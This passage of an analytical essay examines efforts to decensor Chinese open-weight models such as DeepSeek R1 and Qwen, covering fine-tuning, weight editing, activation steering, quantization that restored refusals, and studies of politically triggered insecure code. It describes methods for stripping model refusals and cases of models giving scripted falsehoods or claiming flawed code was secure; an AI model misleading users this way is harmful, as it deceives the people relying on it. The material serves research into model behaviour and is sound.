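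Such a shift would be easy to produce, even by accident, since Rozado's fine-tuning experiment showed that it can take little data. Perplexity's examples all concern subjects on which China's government has something to hide, so a model could learn from them to criticise China as well as to speak freely about it. To check whether this happened, a tester would have to ask R1 and R1-1776 about matters on which the American government's account is doubtful, and about disputes where the Chinese position has merit. If R1-1776 had become more frank in general, it would do better than R1 on the first group and stay fair on the second.

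The objection is easier to make against the 2026 releases, because their developers do not claim to be neutral. Hirundo speaks of realigning Qwen to Western standards. Nous set out to "reinforce Western values", and its test covers free markets and the environment, on which Western countries disagree. A model that moves from 22% to 1% on such a test may have stopped repeating propaganda, or may have adopted the test-makers' opinions. Admirers of R1-1776 sometimes describe it in similar terms. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* praises Perplexity's work as an effort to make a model reflect its user's values instead of its developer's.

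Nous's accuracy score helps separate a change in political stance from an improvement in knowledge, because it rewards only correct facts. It rose by 0.66 points out of five, while the propaganda measure fell almost to its minimum, so the model's political line changed much more than its knowledge improved. These results are strong evidence that someone who holds the weights can rewrite a model's politics, but they show a much smaller gain in its reliability on modern Chinese history.

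## Tests of whether the removal holds and what else changes

Perplexity, Microsoft, Hirundo and Nous tested their models on subjects they chose themselves. Other researchers have since checked whether the censorship returns when the questions change or the model is compressed. They have also compared the accuracy of the new answers with the original R1's knowledge. Two security studies examined whether a Chinese model's political training affects non-political work, such as writing code.

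### A search for refused subjects

A fixed list of questions can find only the censorship its author expects. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that builds its own list instead. The program gets a model to name subjects it avoids, then uses each new subject as the starting point for finding more. Because the model can be wrong about its own limits, the program also has it write six requests about each subject and try to carry them out. It counts a subject as refused if the model declines at least half the time.

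Rager and colleagues first tested how much the crawler misses by running it on Tulu-3-8B, a model trained on the same public safety data that Microsoft drew on for MAI-DS-R1. The data covers 36 topics, so the researchers knew what the crawler should find. Within 1,000 prompts it found 30 of them according to the paper's table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, where asking directly found none of the topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party.

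Perplexity had also decensored that distilled model and released it as R1-1776-70B. Rager and colleagues ran a full-precision copy, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and a quantized copy, which stores each weight in 8 bits and so needs half the memory. In the June 2025 version of the paper, the quantized copy refused 10 clusters of subjects sensitive to the Party, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, the Chinese political system, the Covid-19 pandemic and censorship. The full-precision copy refused none of them. This difference appeared in both English and Chinese.

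When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision copy reasoned about the question and described student-led protests for democracy. The quantized copy skipped its reasoning and apologised that it could not answer. The apology is nearly identical to a refusal by the original R1 that Naseh and colleagues printed in *R1dacted*. This suggests that behaviour from DeepSeek's training had returned, because random damage from compression would be unlikely to reproduce a stock sentence.

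Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals from Perplexity's API, so its customers were getting the censored version too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running a quantized copy, although the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development. Perplexity released R1-1776 in February 2025 and had fixed the problem by 8 April. The 0% censorship rate it reported may have been correct only for the full-precision model.

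The paper doesn't explain why the censorship came back, but rounding is a plausible cause. Eight-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of about 256 evenly spaced levels. If Perplexity's fine-tuning shifted a weight by a tenth of the gap between two levels, the weight would round to the same level as it would have without the fine-tuning about nine times in ten, and to the next level one time in ten. Over many weights the average shift survives, but the rounding errors are typically about three times as large as the shift. Rounding adds the same noise to the changes from DeepSeek's training, so it could explain the censorship's return only if those changes were larger than Perplexity's. That seems likely, since DeepSeek trained its distilled models on far more examples than Perplexity used, but nobody has reported measuring this for these models.

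The result covers one 70-billion-parameter model and one kind of quantization, so it does not show that the full R1-1776 behaves the same way. The crawler also looks for refusals and could miss scripted answers, which R1 gives far more often than it refuses, so a model could pass the test and still repeat the official line.

Naseh and colleagues checked R1-1776 for scripted answers by sending it all 10,030 questions that R1 censors, through Perplexity's API. They found no scripted answers, no refusals, and no cases where the model reasoned at length and then declined. Perplexity's own test had also found a censorship rate of zero, using a very different set of questions. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 73% of the prompts in Perplexity's test but only 13.4% of those in *R1dacted*. Getting zero on two such different tests makes the result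 more credible than Perplexity's test alone did.

However, Naseh and colleagues probably tested the API after Perplexity's fix, and the same questions might have produced refusals in March. They do not say when they ran their queries, but they cite web pages that they opened on 23 April 2025, about two weeks after the fix.

### Open answers and accurate answers

A decensored model can answer every question and still get facts wrong. It is difficult to check R1-1776's facts against those of the original R1 because R1 censors these questions. Naseh and colleagues noticed that R1 skips its reasoning when it censors, so they prompted it to reason before answering. It then gave full answers to 97.86% of the 10,030 questions. Of the other 215, it reasoned and then declined to answer 202, and refused 13 outright. Because the researchers had not changed R1's weights, the model must have learned at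 least some of the relevant facts before or despite its censorship training.

They then drew 600 questions from the set, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and had LLMs compare the two models' answers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 each judged which answer was more factually accurate. GPT-4.1 also judged which was closer to a reference answer from OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

| What the judge compared | Judge | Chose the original R1, reasoning first | Chose R1-1776 |
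|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| Factual accuracy | o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Closeness to o3-mini-high's answer | GPT-4.1 | 69.83% | 30.17% |

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the judges' preference for R1. If the models were equally accurate, a judge would choose R1 in about half of the 600 comparisons, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate is four standard errors above half, and o3's is six.

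The comparison is weaker evidence of how large the difference is. Each judge had to choose one answer, so a trivial slip counted as much as an invented biography. A judge may also favour an answer for its length or tone but cite its facts as the reason, and both judges come from the same company. The judges' knowledge of obscure Chinese dissidents may be poor. Naseh and colleagues do not report having historians check the verdicts, which would have been the most useful addition to the study.

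The printed example is a plain error, though. Asked about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, R1-1776 described him as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto calling for constitutional democracy and an end to one-party rule. GPT-4.1 rejected both claims. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but did not write it. The original R1 described his role correctly and also mentioned that he had founded the China Democracy Party.

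R1-1776 wrongly placed a lesser-known dissident in two of the most famous episodes of Chinese dissent. The model was trained on many critical answers about China, and it may well have learned to give a detailed account of repression even when its knowledge has gaps, but this is a guess from one example. R1 had the correct biography, so the retraining either altered that knowledge or changed how the model used it. Perplexity's four benchmarks were unlikely to reveal such a problem.

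The third row of the table is relevant to whether Perplexity replaced a Chinese slant with an American one. If R1-1776 had absorbed the outlook of American models, its answers should be closer to o3-mini-high's than R1's are, but in GPT-4.1's comparison they were further away. Naseh and colleagues treat o3-mini-high as relatively unbiased on China and suggest that R1-1776 may still be biased. However, distance from one American model is a weak measure of bias, because R1-1776 may have overshot towards criticism of China, or its answers may differ from o3-mini-high's mainly in length and emphasis.

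The researchers question whether retraining is worth the cost when a prompt gets similar results for free. A prompt may be enough for someone who wants one answer. A company that builds a product on R1 has more reason to retrain, since prompting leaves the censorship in the weights and fails on about 2% of the questions. Prompting also depends on knowing how the model lays out its reasoning, which DeepSeek shows and some other developers hide.

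### Removing refusals and removing the official line

People who want a model that refuses less can now get one quickly. Another team removed the refusals from Qwen3.8-27B within two days of its release by Alibaba, according to EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026). Such methods target a model's general tendency to refuse requests, whatever the topic.

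They do little about an answer that was never a refusal, such as Qwen's false statement to CBS News about labour camps for Uyghurs, because correcting it means changing what the model asserts. The hobbyist's BigBubba adapter barely managed this on Qwen3.8, though the same training data had worked on Qwen3.6. Nous, however, reported removing nearly all the unwanted answers from Qwen3.8.

Nous worked on a much larger scale, but the two tests also differed. The hobbyist's questions about the Party required truthful answers, while Nous's main measure counted only unwanted content. The factual accuracy of Nous's model stayed mediocre, so it might also fail a fair number of questions on a test like the hobbyist's.

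A model that no longer refuses may still avoid charged words. A Morgin.ai article, discussed on Hacker News as *Even 'uncensored' models can't say what they want* (2026), examined the probabilities that models assign to 1,177 such words. A version of Qwen3.5-9B with its refusals removed was no freer with these words than the original. In the discussion, a poster writing as the article's author says that fine-tuning kept softening the charged word.

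Counting refusals does not detect changes in word choice. If a model would naturally use a certain word in 20% of its answers to a question, and training cut this to 1%, the model would still answer every time and occasionally use the word. Only someone who looked at the probabilities, or read hundreds of answers, would notice the change. Low probabilities do not prove that anyone intended them, because pre-training text also determines which words a model prefers. If most of that text uses a milder term, the model will too. Morgin.ai's comparison is therefore good evidence that removing refusals does not change word choice, but weaker evidence about where the cautious wording came from.

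### Code for clients the Party dislikes

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a different kind of side effect. The American cybersecurity company tested whether R1 writes less secure code when the prompt mentions a group or place that is politically sensitive in China. It ran the full R1 from its published weights, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of the client that were irrelevant to the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model, and an LLM judge rated the security of the code from 1 to 5.

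R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt did not describe the client, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CBS News later reported it as 50% more security vulnerabilities, but the figure is the share of responses with vulnerable code, which can rise without each program having more flaws.

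Each description has 250 responses, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, a rise of 20 programs would occur by chance in roughly one comparison in 70. With 120 descriptions, one or two rises that large would be likely even if none of the descriptions had any effect, so the Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks. The pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, and these increases would be unlikely to fall by chance on the groups and places about which the Party is most sensitive.

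The judge seems accurate enough to compare clients. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 responses that a human annotator scored using the same criteria. Random mistakes at that rate would tend to hide a difference between clients. Mistakes could create a difference only if the judge rated code more harshly when it mentioned, say, Uyghurs.

Some of the failures were serious. For a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote PHP payment code that was invalid and stored secret values in the program itself. R1 still claimed that the code followed PayPal's best practices. When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, R1 wrote secure code for the same task. In a follow-up experiment with several sensitive terms in one prompt, it built a working website for Uyghurs on which anyone could open the administration page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated this several times and found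 severe flaws every time. The websites R1 built for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, whereas Western models almost always complied. Before refusing in its final answer, R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning. On the direct political questions in *R1dacted*, it usually skipped the reasoning. DeepSeek's training can therefore cause a refusal before or after R1 reasons, so a prompt that only gets R1 to reason will not always get an answer.

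Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) covers newer models and a different client, the American government. In May 2026 the consultancy compared Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the prompt said that the code was for an American federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by much less, 5% for one and 20% for the other. Kimi's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%.

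These percentages rest on few programs. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists 3,389 test runs, but the consultancy scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities, citing refusals. That is about 200 programs per model, or seven or eight for each of the 27 client descriptions if spread evenly, so a single very bad program would change the average considerably. The consultancy repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the 130% may rest on more programs than that, but still on fewer than the 250 responses CrowdStrike used for each description.

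The refusal test in the same study has a good control. Booz Allen wrote requests for tools that American agencies might want for work China's government would oppose, such as software to detect a Chinese state hacking group, and paired them with versions about Russia. A model that refuses military work in general should refuse both versions, while one that is biased only toward China should refuse only the China version. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version and complied with the Russia version "in all cases", but the study's chart shows that no model refused more than 80% of the China-related tasks and some refused far fewer. The pattern may well be real, but the study overstates it.

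Booz Allen has an interest in the outcome, since it works for the American government and has invested in tools for evaluating AI models. It recommends that the government ban untrusted models, including the Chinese ones it tested. It tested only one American model, an expensive one, so its results cannot separate the effect of a model's country of origin from that of its general quality. Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately.

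### Whether political training causes the weaker code

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that during its political training R1 learned to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association lowered the quality of its code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to test this explanation. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

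Other explanations fit the same data. R1 may have learned the associations in pre-training, from Chinese internet text about these groups, before DeepSeek trained it to behave in any particular way. Or the sensitive subject may distract the model, because reasoning about whether it may help Falun Gong leaves less reasoning for the login page's code. One trial in Booz Allen's appendix is consistent with distraction. MiniMax's reasoning addressed whether a rule against military assistance applied to a request for air-defence code. The model then wrote the code, with more flaws than usual, including calls to six software packages that do not exist.

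Kimi's results are evidence against a simple link between censorship and bad code. Booz Allen reported that it refused politically sensitive work about as often as the other Chinese models, citing Chinese law in English, yet its code for the federal agency was no worse than its code for anyone else. But we can't draw conclusions from this about R1 and Tibet, because an American agency is a different kind of trigger from a group that the Chinese state persecutes.

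Decensored models make a better test possible, since they have the same pre-training as the original and differ mainly in the later training. A researcher could give R1 and R1-1776 the same tasks, once for a neutral client and once for a sensitive one. If *N* is the share of vulnerable programs for the neutral client and *S* the share for the sensitive one, the effect of decensoring on the gap is

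(*S* − *N*) after decensoring − (*S* − *N*) before decensoring.

For R1 and the Tibet client, the gap before decensoring is 27.2 − 19 = 8.2 points. If the political training caused the gap and Perplexity removed that training, the gap should fall to about zero, making the expression about −8.2. Subtracting the neutral client's rate controls for any change in code quality that retraining might cause for all clients, regardless of politics.

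The test would need more data than either study collected for a single client. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an 8-point gap had disappeared, a researcher would need roughly 800 programs for each of the four combinations, over three times as many as CrowdStrike had for each description. This is feasible for a company that has already run 30,250 requests per model.

CrowdStrike reports no results for a decensored R1. Hirundo compared a Qwen model before and after editing its weights, but the figures in CBS News come from political prompts. According to those figures, the edit changed the model's political answers, though Hirundo still counted 14 of the 500 answers as censored or slanted afterward. Even if the model largely kept its coding ability, as Hirundo claims, it may still write worse code for one client than for another.

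If the gap between clients remained after the edit, political post-training would be a less likely cause and associations from pre-training a more likely one. Political post-training could still be the cause, because an edit aimed at political answers could leave other effects of the same training in place, much as Perplexity's quantized model still had DeepSeek's refusals. If the gap disappeared, that would strongly support CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, provided that the code for neutral clients had not changed as well.

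## Studies of where in the model the censorship sits

How much someone must change to decensor a model depends on when the model acquired its political dispositions. If the developer added them in post-training, decensoring has to undo only the last and smallest part of the training. If they came from the pre-training text, they are mixed in with everything else the model learned, and a modest number of new examples may not change all of them. Nous Research, which made Arete-27B, claims that the bias in Chinese models is superficial and added late in training, but it tested only the models' answers. Other researchers have compared models from before and after post-training, or examined the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a question.

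### The same models before and after post-training

Researchers have generally assumed that political bias comes from the pre-training text. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested this on seven open-weight models, one each from three Western laboratories (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, Zhipu and 01.AI). They compared each base model with the chat model the laboratory had post-trained from it.

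The researchers used 79 short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft in its airspace. They filled in the names from 28 pairs of countries, told the stories in English, French and Chinese, and had each model choose which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the order of the countries, and varied which one was the aggressor, so a model that prefers the letter A would come out neutral. The main results use the 31 stories in which the answers usually reversed between the two questions, as they should if the model favours one side.

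Bladon and Bent report the results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that a model assigns to A and to B as its next word:

log-odds = ln(*P*(A) / *P*(B))

If the two answers are equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the log-odds are 0. A score of +1 means A is about 2.7 times as likely as B, and +3 means about 20 times. In the scores below, a positive number means the model favours China over the other country.

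| Model (English prompts) | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 9B (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Qwen 2.5 changed the most. The base model's score was too close to zero to distinguish from neutral, even though Bladon and Bent describe its pre-training text as mainly Chinese. After post-training, the model was about 18 times as likely to side with China as with the other country. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift in the odds, but the base model's odds were slightly below even, so the shift was about 21-fold.

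The evidence from the other Chinese models is weaker. None of them ended clearly on China's side, and Yi moved slightly against it. GLM moved towards China, but its base model behaved so unlike the other six that Zhipu may already have trained it on instructions. The three Western models moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction associated with their developer's home. A split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight, so the count alone is weak evidence. With a test that also uses the size of each shift, the figure is about one in 30. The study is strong evidence that Alibaba's post-training changed which side Qwen takes, but only suggestive evidence about laboratories in general.

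Qwen's preference also extended beyond sensitive subjects. It was as strong in procedural disputes, such as those over airspace or trade, as in disputes over sovereignty or nuclear programmes (+3.09 against +3.10). When Bladon and Bent used invented countries, Qwen rated Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, highest and Bretherland lowest. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference by only about half. Training a model to recite set answers about Taiwan would not obviously have such broad effects. Alibaba may not have intended them, since training for helpfulness or harmlessness can also change which country a model favours.

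The test leaves out the subjects on which Chinese models are most heavily censored. Bladon and Bent needed stories that would make sense with any two countries, which excluded Taiwan, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the origins of Covid-19. Their results therefore concern taking sides in disputes, and are not direct evidence about refusals, scripted answers or false statements of fact.

A forced choice can also exaggerate a preference. When Bladon and Bent let the models write a sentence or two of reasoning first, Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices split almost evenly between China and the other country. A forced choice can also hide a preference in a base model, which has not learned to answer questions. Mistral's base model gave A and B a combined probability of only 0.04% in English, so its score means very little. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training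 may sometimes have made an existing preference visible to the test instead of creating it.

### Tiananmen in a base model and in DeepSeek-V3

One blogger's 2026 analysis of Qwen3.5-9B reports that the base model, when continuing a text, gives accurate accounts of Tiananmen, Tank Man and the allegations of organ harvesting from Falun Gong members, and frames them as a Western source would. By contrast, in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) gave the released chat model 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, and an LLM judge scored its answers an average of 5 on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda).

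If both results are right, Alibaba's post-training replaced an accurate account of 1989 with the official one. The base-model result is the weaker of the two because it comes from one blogger and because a base model's account depends on the text it is continuing. The model's pre-training text probably contained both versions of 1989, so an opening written like a Chinese government statement might well have produced the official one.

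DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a similar comparison, though neither is a base model. Naseh and colleagues tested V3 on the questions that R1 censored, and V3 censored 13.4% of them, with 1,296 scripted answers and 48 refusals. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen. DeepSeek built both models on the same base model, so they share their pre-training but differ in later training. If the pre-training text alone had produced the scripted answers, V3 should have given them about as often as R1 did.

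The real gap between the two models is smaller than this suggests, because the questions were selected for R1's censorship. V3 was only about 12 points behind R1 on Perplexity's test. Naseh and colleagues also ran V3 on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where they could not rule out filters or other changes by the host. The comparison is decent evidence that post-training determined how often each model censors, but it doesn't show how their shared base model would have answered.

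### Directions linked to refusal and to skipped reasoning

As a model processes a question, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the average point for questions the model refuses differs from the average for questions it answers, the line from one average to the other is a direction associated with refusal. A question's position along that line indicates how likely the model is to refuse it. Shifting the activations along the line while the model writes its answer should make a refusal more or less likely, without changing the weights.

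Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found a direction for refusal in the activations of eight open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi. On one set of harmful requests, shifting Qwen2.5-7B away from refusal cut its average probability of refusing from 91% to 6%. Shifting it the other way along the same direction raised its probability of refusing harmless instructions from 1% to 100%.

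Those tests used harmful and harmless requests. To study political censorship, Cyberey and Evans tested three of the models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 on 1,455 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The distilled models skipped their reasoning on most of these prompts, as the full R1 does, but rarely skipped it on harmful requests.

| Distilled model | Refused sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning on sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning on harmful prompts |
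|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 60% | 2% |
| 7 billion parameters | 32% | 75% | 5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 44% | 75% | 3% |

When a model refused a sensitive prompt, it nearly always skipped its reasoning too. On another 33 to 44% of the sensitive prompts, it skipped its reasoning but still answered, often with something close to the Chinese government's position. Cyberey and Evans call this skipping of reasoning "thought suppression", and they found a direction in the 7-billion-parameter model's activations that tracks it. When they shifted the activations against that direction, the model reasoned again and could use facts already in its weights to list reasons why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China, including government censorship.

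Their second example is harder to interpret. When asked about Taiwan's independence, the unmodified model restated Beijing's position. Moderate steering made it describe the question as complex, and stronger steering made it call Taiwan an independent nation. Taiwan's status is a political dispute, so the strongest setting did not uncover a hidden fact. Steering can push a model past openness into the opposite opinion, depending on the strength a person chooses. Both examples are individual answers, and Cyberey and Evans report no rate of accurate answers after steering.

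Naseh and colleagues found censorship on less than 0.5% of their questions when they tested DeepSeek's distilled models. The two teams used different prompts, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. DeepSeek recommends starting the model's output with text that forces it to reason, and Naseh and colleagues, who used DeepSeek's recommended sampling temperature, may have followed this advice too. If so, the first few characters of the output would determine whether most of the censorship appears.

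### Recognising a subject and censoring it

A direction in a model's activations can mark a political subject without being related to censorship. Frank trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a question was politically sensitive in China. The probes classified all 48 training questions correctly, but probes that separated questions about food from questions about technology did just as well, and so did probes trained on random labels, because 48 points are easy to divide in a space of thousands of dimensions.

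A better test is to train the probe on five sensitive topics and try it on a sixth. Frank did this with eight models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and accuracy was between 92% and 100% in all of them. Models that censor and models that don't both represent these questions as a distinct kind, but they learned to respond differently. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, refused none of the sensitive prompts in English and about 6% in Chinese, though Frank kept it out of the main results because of problems with its data. In the companion paper *How Alignment Routes* (2026), probes could pick out the sensitive questions in both Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, but 94% of Qwen's Chinese answers were propaganda, while 88% of GLM's were accurate.

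Frank then tried to remove the political direction from four models and considers three of them successes. In those three, human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the change and 17 after it, while evasions fell from six to four. Differences of two answers could easily be chance, so the counts are weak support for Frank's summary that the change produced accurate answers in most of the models. Two of the three, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4-mini, also had little censorship to remove, since they refused few or none of the sensitive prompts in English to begin with.

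The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but gave false accounts of historical events. It replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and Mao's Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Of its 96 answers, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that this model's representation of political sensitivity is entangled with its knowledge of the events. The strength of the intervention may be partly responsible, since Frank subtracted the political component 2 to 20 times over, and subtracting it once would have cancelled it. But removing the direction for refusing harmful requests from the same model produced no wrong events, so the damage does seem specific to the political direction.

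Frank also compared the political direction with the one for refusing harmful requests by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. In four of five models, the cosine never exceeded 0.07. Limits that developers train with the same methods can therefore be separate inside the model, which would help explain how Microsoft could loosen one kind in R1 while tightening another. In the early layers of the fifth model, GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another, so the result depends on the prompts. A direction taken from Qwen3-8B had almost no effect on GLM-4-9B, which refused five of 48 prompts before and four after, so anyone editing models this way has to find a new direction for each one.

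Such edits may be less effective on newer models. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of 16 sensitive prompts in Chinese, while the two Qwen3.5 models that Frank tested, released ten months later, refused none and received the maximum propaganda score. The trend is tentative because the test used few prompts and a single LLM judge. If it continues, a refusal direction will miss most of the censorship in these models.

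### Knowledge that a model has but withholds

Decensoring is easier if the facts are already in the weights. GLM-Z1-9B, one of Zhipu's reasoning models, gave Frank detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English but refused questions on Tiananmen and Hong Kong in Chinese, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those refusals.

Chinese open-weight models are useful to researchers who study deception. These researchers have usually trained models to lie or keep a secret and then tested ways of getting them to tell the truth, but a model trained to lie for an experiment may not resemble one that misleads for other reasons. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead use Chinese models that developers trained to censor for their own purposes. They found that Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly.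 A model with no knowledge of an event is unlikely to describe it correctly by luck, so the occasional correct answers suggest that the false ones are not simply due to missing knowledge. They also test whether changes to the prompt or the weights can make a model answer truthfully, and whether a false answer can be recognised as false.

A false answer does not by itself show that the model knew the truth. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests whether probes can detect deception, includes a set of questions on Chinese politics. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reads each question and final answer, but not the model's reasoning, and labels the answer truthful, deceptive or a refusal. A model that never saw an event in pre-training could invent an account of it and get the same "deceptive" label as a model that was concealing what it had learned. LLM judges also make mistakes on these subjects. In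 Frank's comparison, they reported political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

### How deep the political training goes

Nous's description of the censorship as a thin layer fits much of this evidence if "thin" refers to the amount of training involved. Qwen 2.5 took no side before post-training, and R1 fully answered nearly all the questions it censors once a prompt made it reason. But the description is misleading about where the censorship sits. Frank's interventions worked best 40 to 65% of the way through the network's layers, so the behaviour does not seem to sit in a few final layers that someone could strip off.

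*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) objects to the idea that fine-tuning adds a removable layer. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so there is no neutral model underneath to uncover. Lin concludes that developers should treat any later fine-tuning as real training and check what else it changed. Lin argues from how training works and ran no decensoring experiments, but several results agree with the argument. Qwen3-8B lost historical knowledge along with its refusals, and R1-1776 gave a false biography of a dissident whom the original R1 described correctly.

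Nous and Lin disagree less than their wording suggests. Weights that a developer has changed can be changed again, often with little data, and each change can have side effects. The hobbyist's result in *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* is a problem for Nous's account in particular, because if the layer of censorship is thin, its thickness varies between Qwen releases.

There is also some evidence of a slant from the pre-training text, which for a Chinese model is likely to include state media. In Bladon and Bent's test, all seven base models, including the Western ones, favoured China more when the stories were in Chinese than in English. The differences were small, from 0.06 to 0.81, but all seven would shift the same way by chance only about one time in 64 (or one in 128 if the direction were specified in advance). However, Bladon and Bent had the stories translated in the style of Xinhua, the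 Chinese state news agency, so the wording of the prompts could have caused the shift. The pre-training text could also explain why Qwen3.5-9B still avoided charged words in Morgin.ai's test.

The gap between R1 and V3 suggests that refusals and scripted answers depend heavily on post-training. Qwen 2.5's tendency to side with China also depends heavily on it, although nobody has shown the same for other Chinese laboratories' models. Word choice and missing facts are the most likely to come from the pre-training text and the hardest to correct with a short round of fine-tuning.

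Bladon and Bent propose repeating their test on OLMo, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, to find the stage at which a preference appears. OLMo is American, so the results could not show what a Chinese developer does. For a Chinese model, the most direct test would be to ask its base model about the subjects that the chat model censors. If the base model answers accurately, a decensorer mainly has to get the chat model to use information it already has. If not, the decensorer also has to supply the facts.

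## Models built on Chinese weights or outputs without any decensoring

Most companies that build on a Chinese open-weight model train it further to improve its Japanese or its coding, or use its answers as training data for their own model, without trying to change how it handles political topics. Training for another purpose might accidentally weaken or remove the censorship, and training on a Chinese model's answers might spread it to a model that had none. There is little evidence on how often either happens, and two studies of DeepSeek's own distilled models seem to contradict each other.

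### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek built four of its six distilled models on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Llama, from the American company Meta. Naseh and colleagues asked all six the 10,030 English questions that R1 censors. The 70-billion-parameter Llama version censored 15 of them (0.15%). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version had the highest rate, 0.30%. Most of the censored questions concerned Tiananmen. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have ended up in DeepSeek's distillation data.

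Rager and colleagues ran their crawler on the same 70-billion-parameter Llama version. The model refused requests in every group of Party-sensitive subjects they compared, including Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, protests and the Covid-19 pandemic. Llama 3.3, the model DeepSeek had started from, refused none of these, so the refusals almost certainly came from DeepSeek's distillation.

The results disagree partly because the teams counted different things. Naseh and colleagues report a share of questions, whereas the crawler lists refused subjects, which cannot be converted into a percentage. But both tests covered subjects such as Taiwan, and a model that refuses most requests about a subject in one test should not answer almost every question about it in the other.

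A likelier explanation is how the model began its replies. Rager and colleagues forced the opening words of the model's reasoning when they had it list subjects, but when they tested whether it refused, they left it free to skip its reasoning. Naseh and colleagues may have used the opening that DeepSeek recommends to make the model reason. The gap between their results and Cyberey and Evans's also suggests this, as does one of the examples Naseh and colleagues print. A user asks how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits", and the model's reasoning section contains only an introduction of itself as DeepSeek's assistant, followed by a stock refusal. The model seems to have had to fill a section that it would otherwise have left empty.

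The crawler may understate the censorship because it misses scripted answers. Rager and colleagues examined 300 of the model's responses, about half of them refusals. The model skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals, but only 60% of the responses without reasoning were refusals. In roughly 96 responses, then, the model skipped its reasoning and still answered. Some of these were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer answers that took the Party's position.

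Skipping the reasoning does not by itself cause a refusal. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused three, one of them about types of tea. So the distilled models inherited R1's censorship, although it may not appear when they are made to reason.

### Japanese models retrained from Qwen

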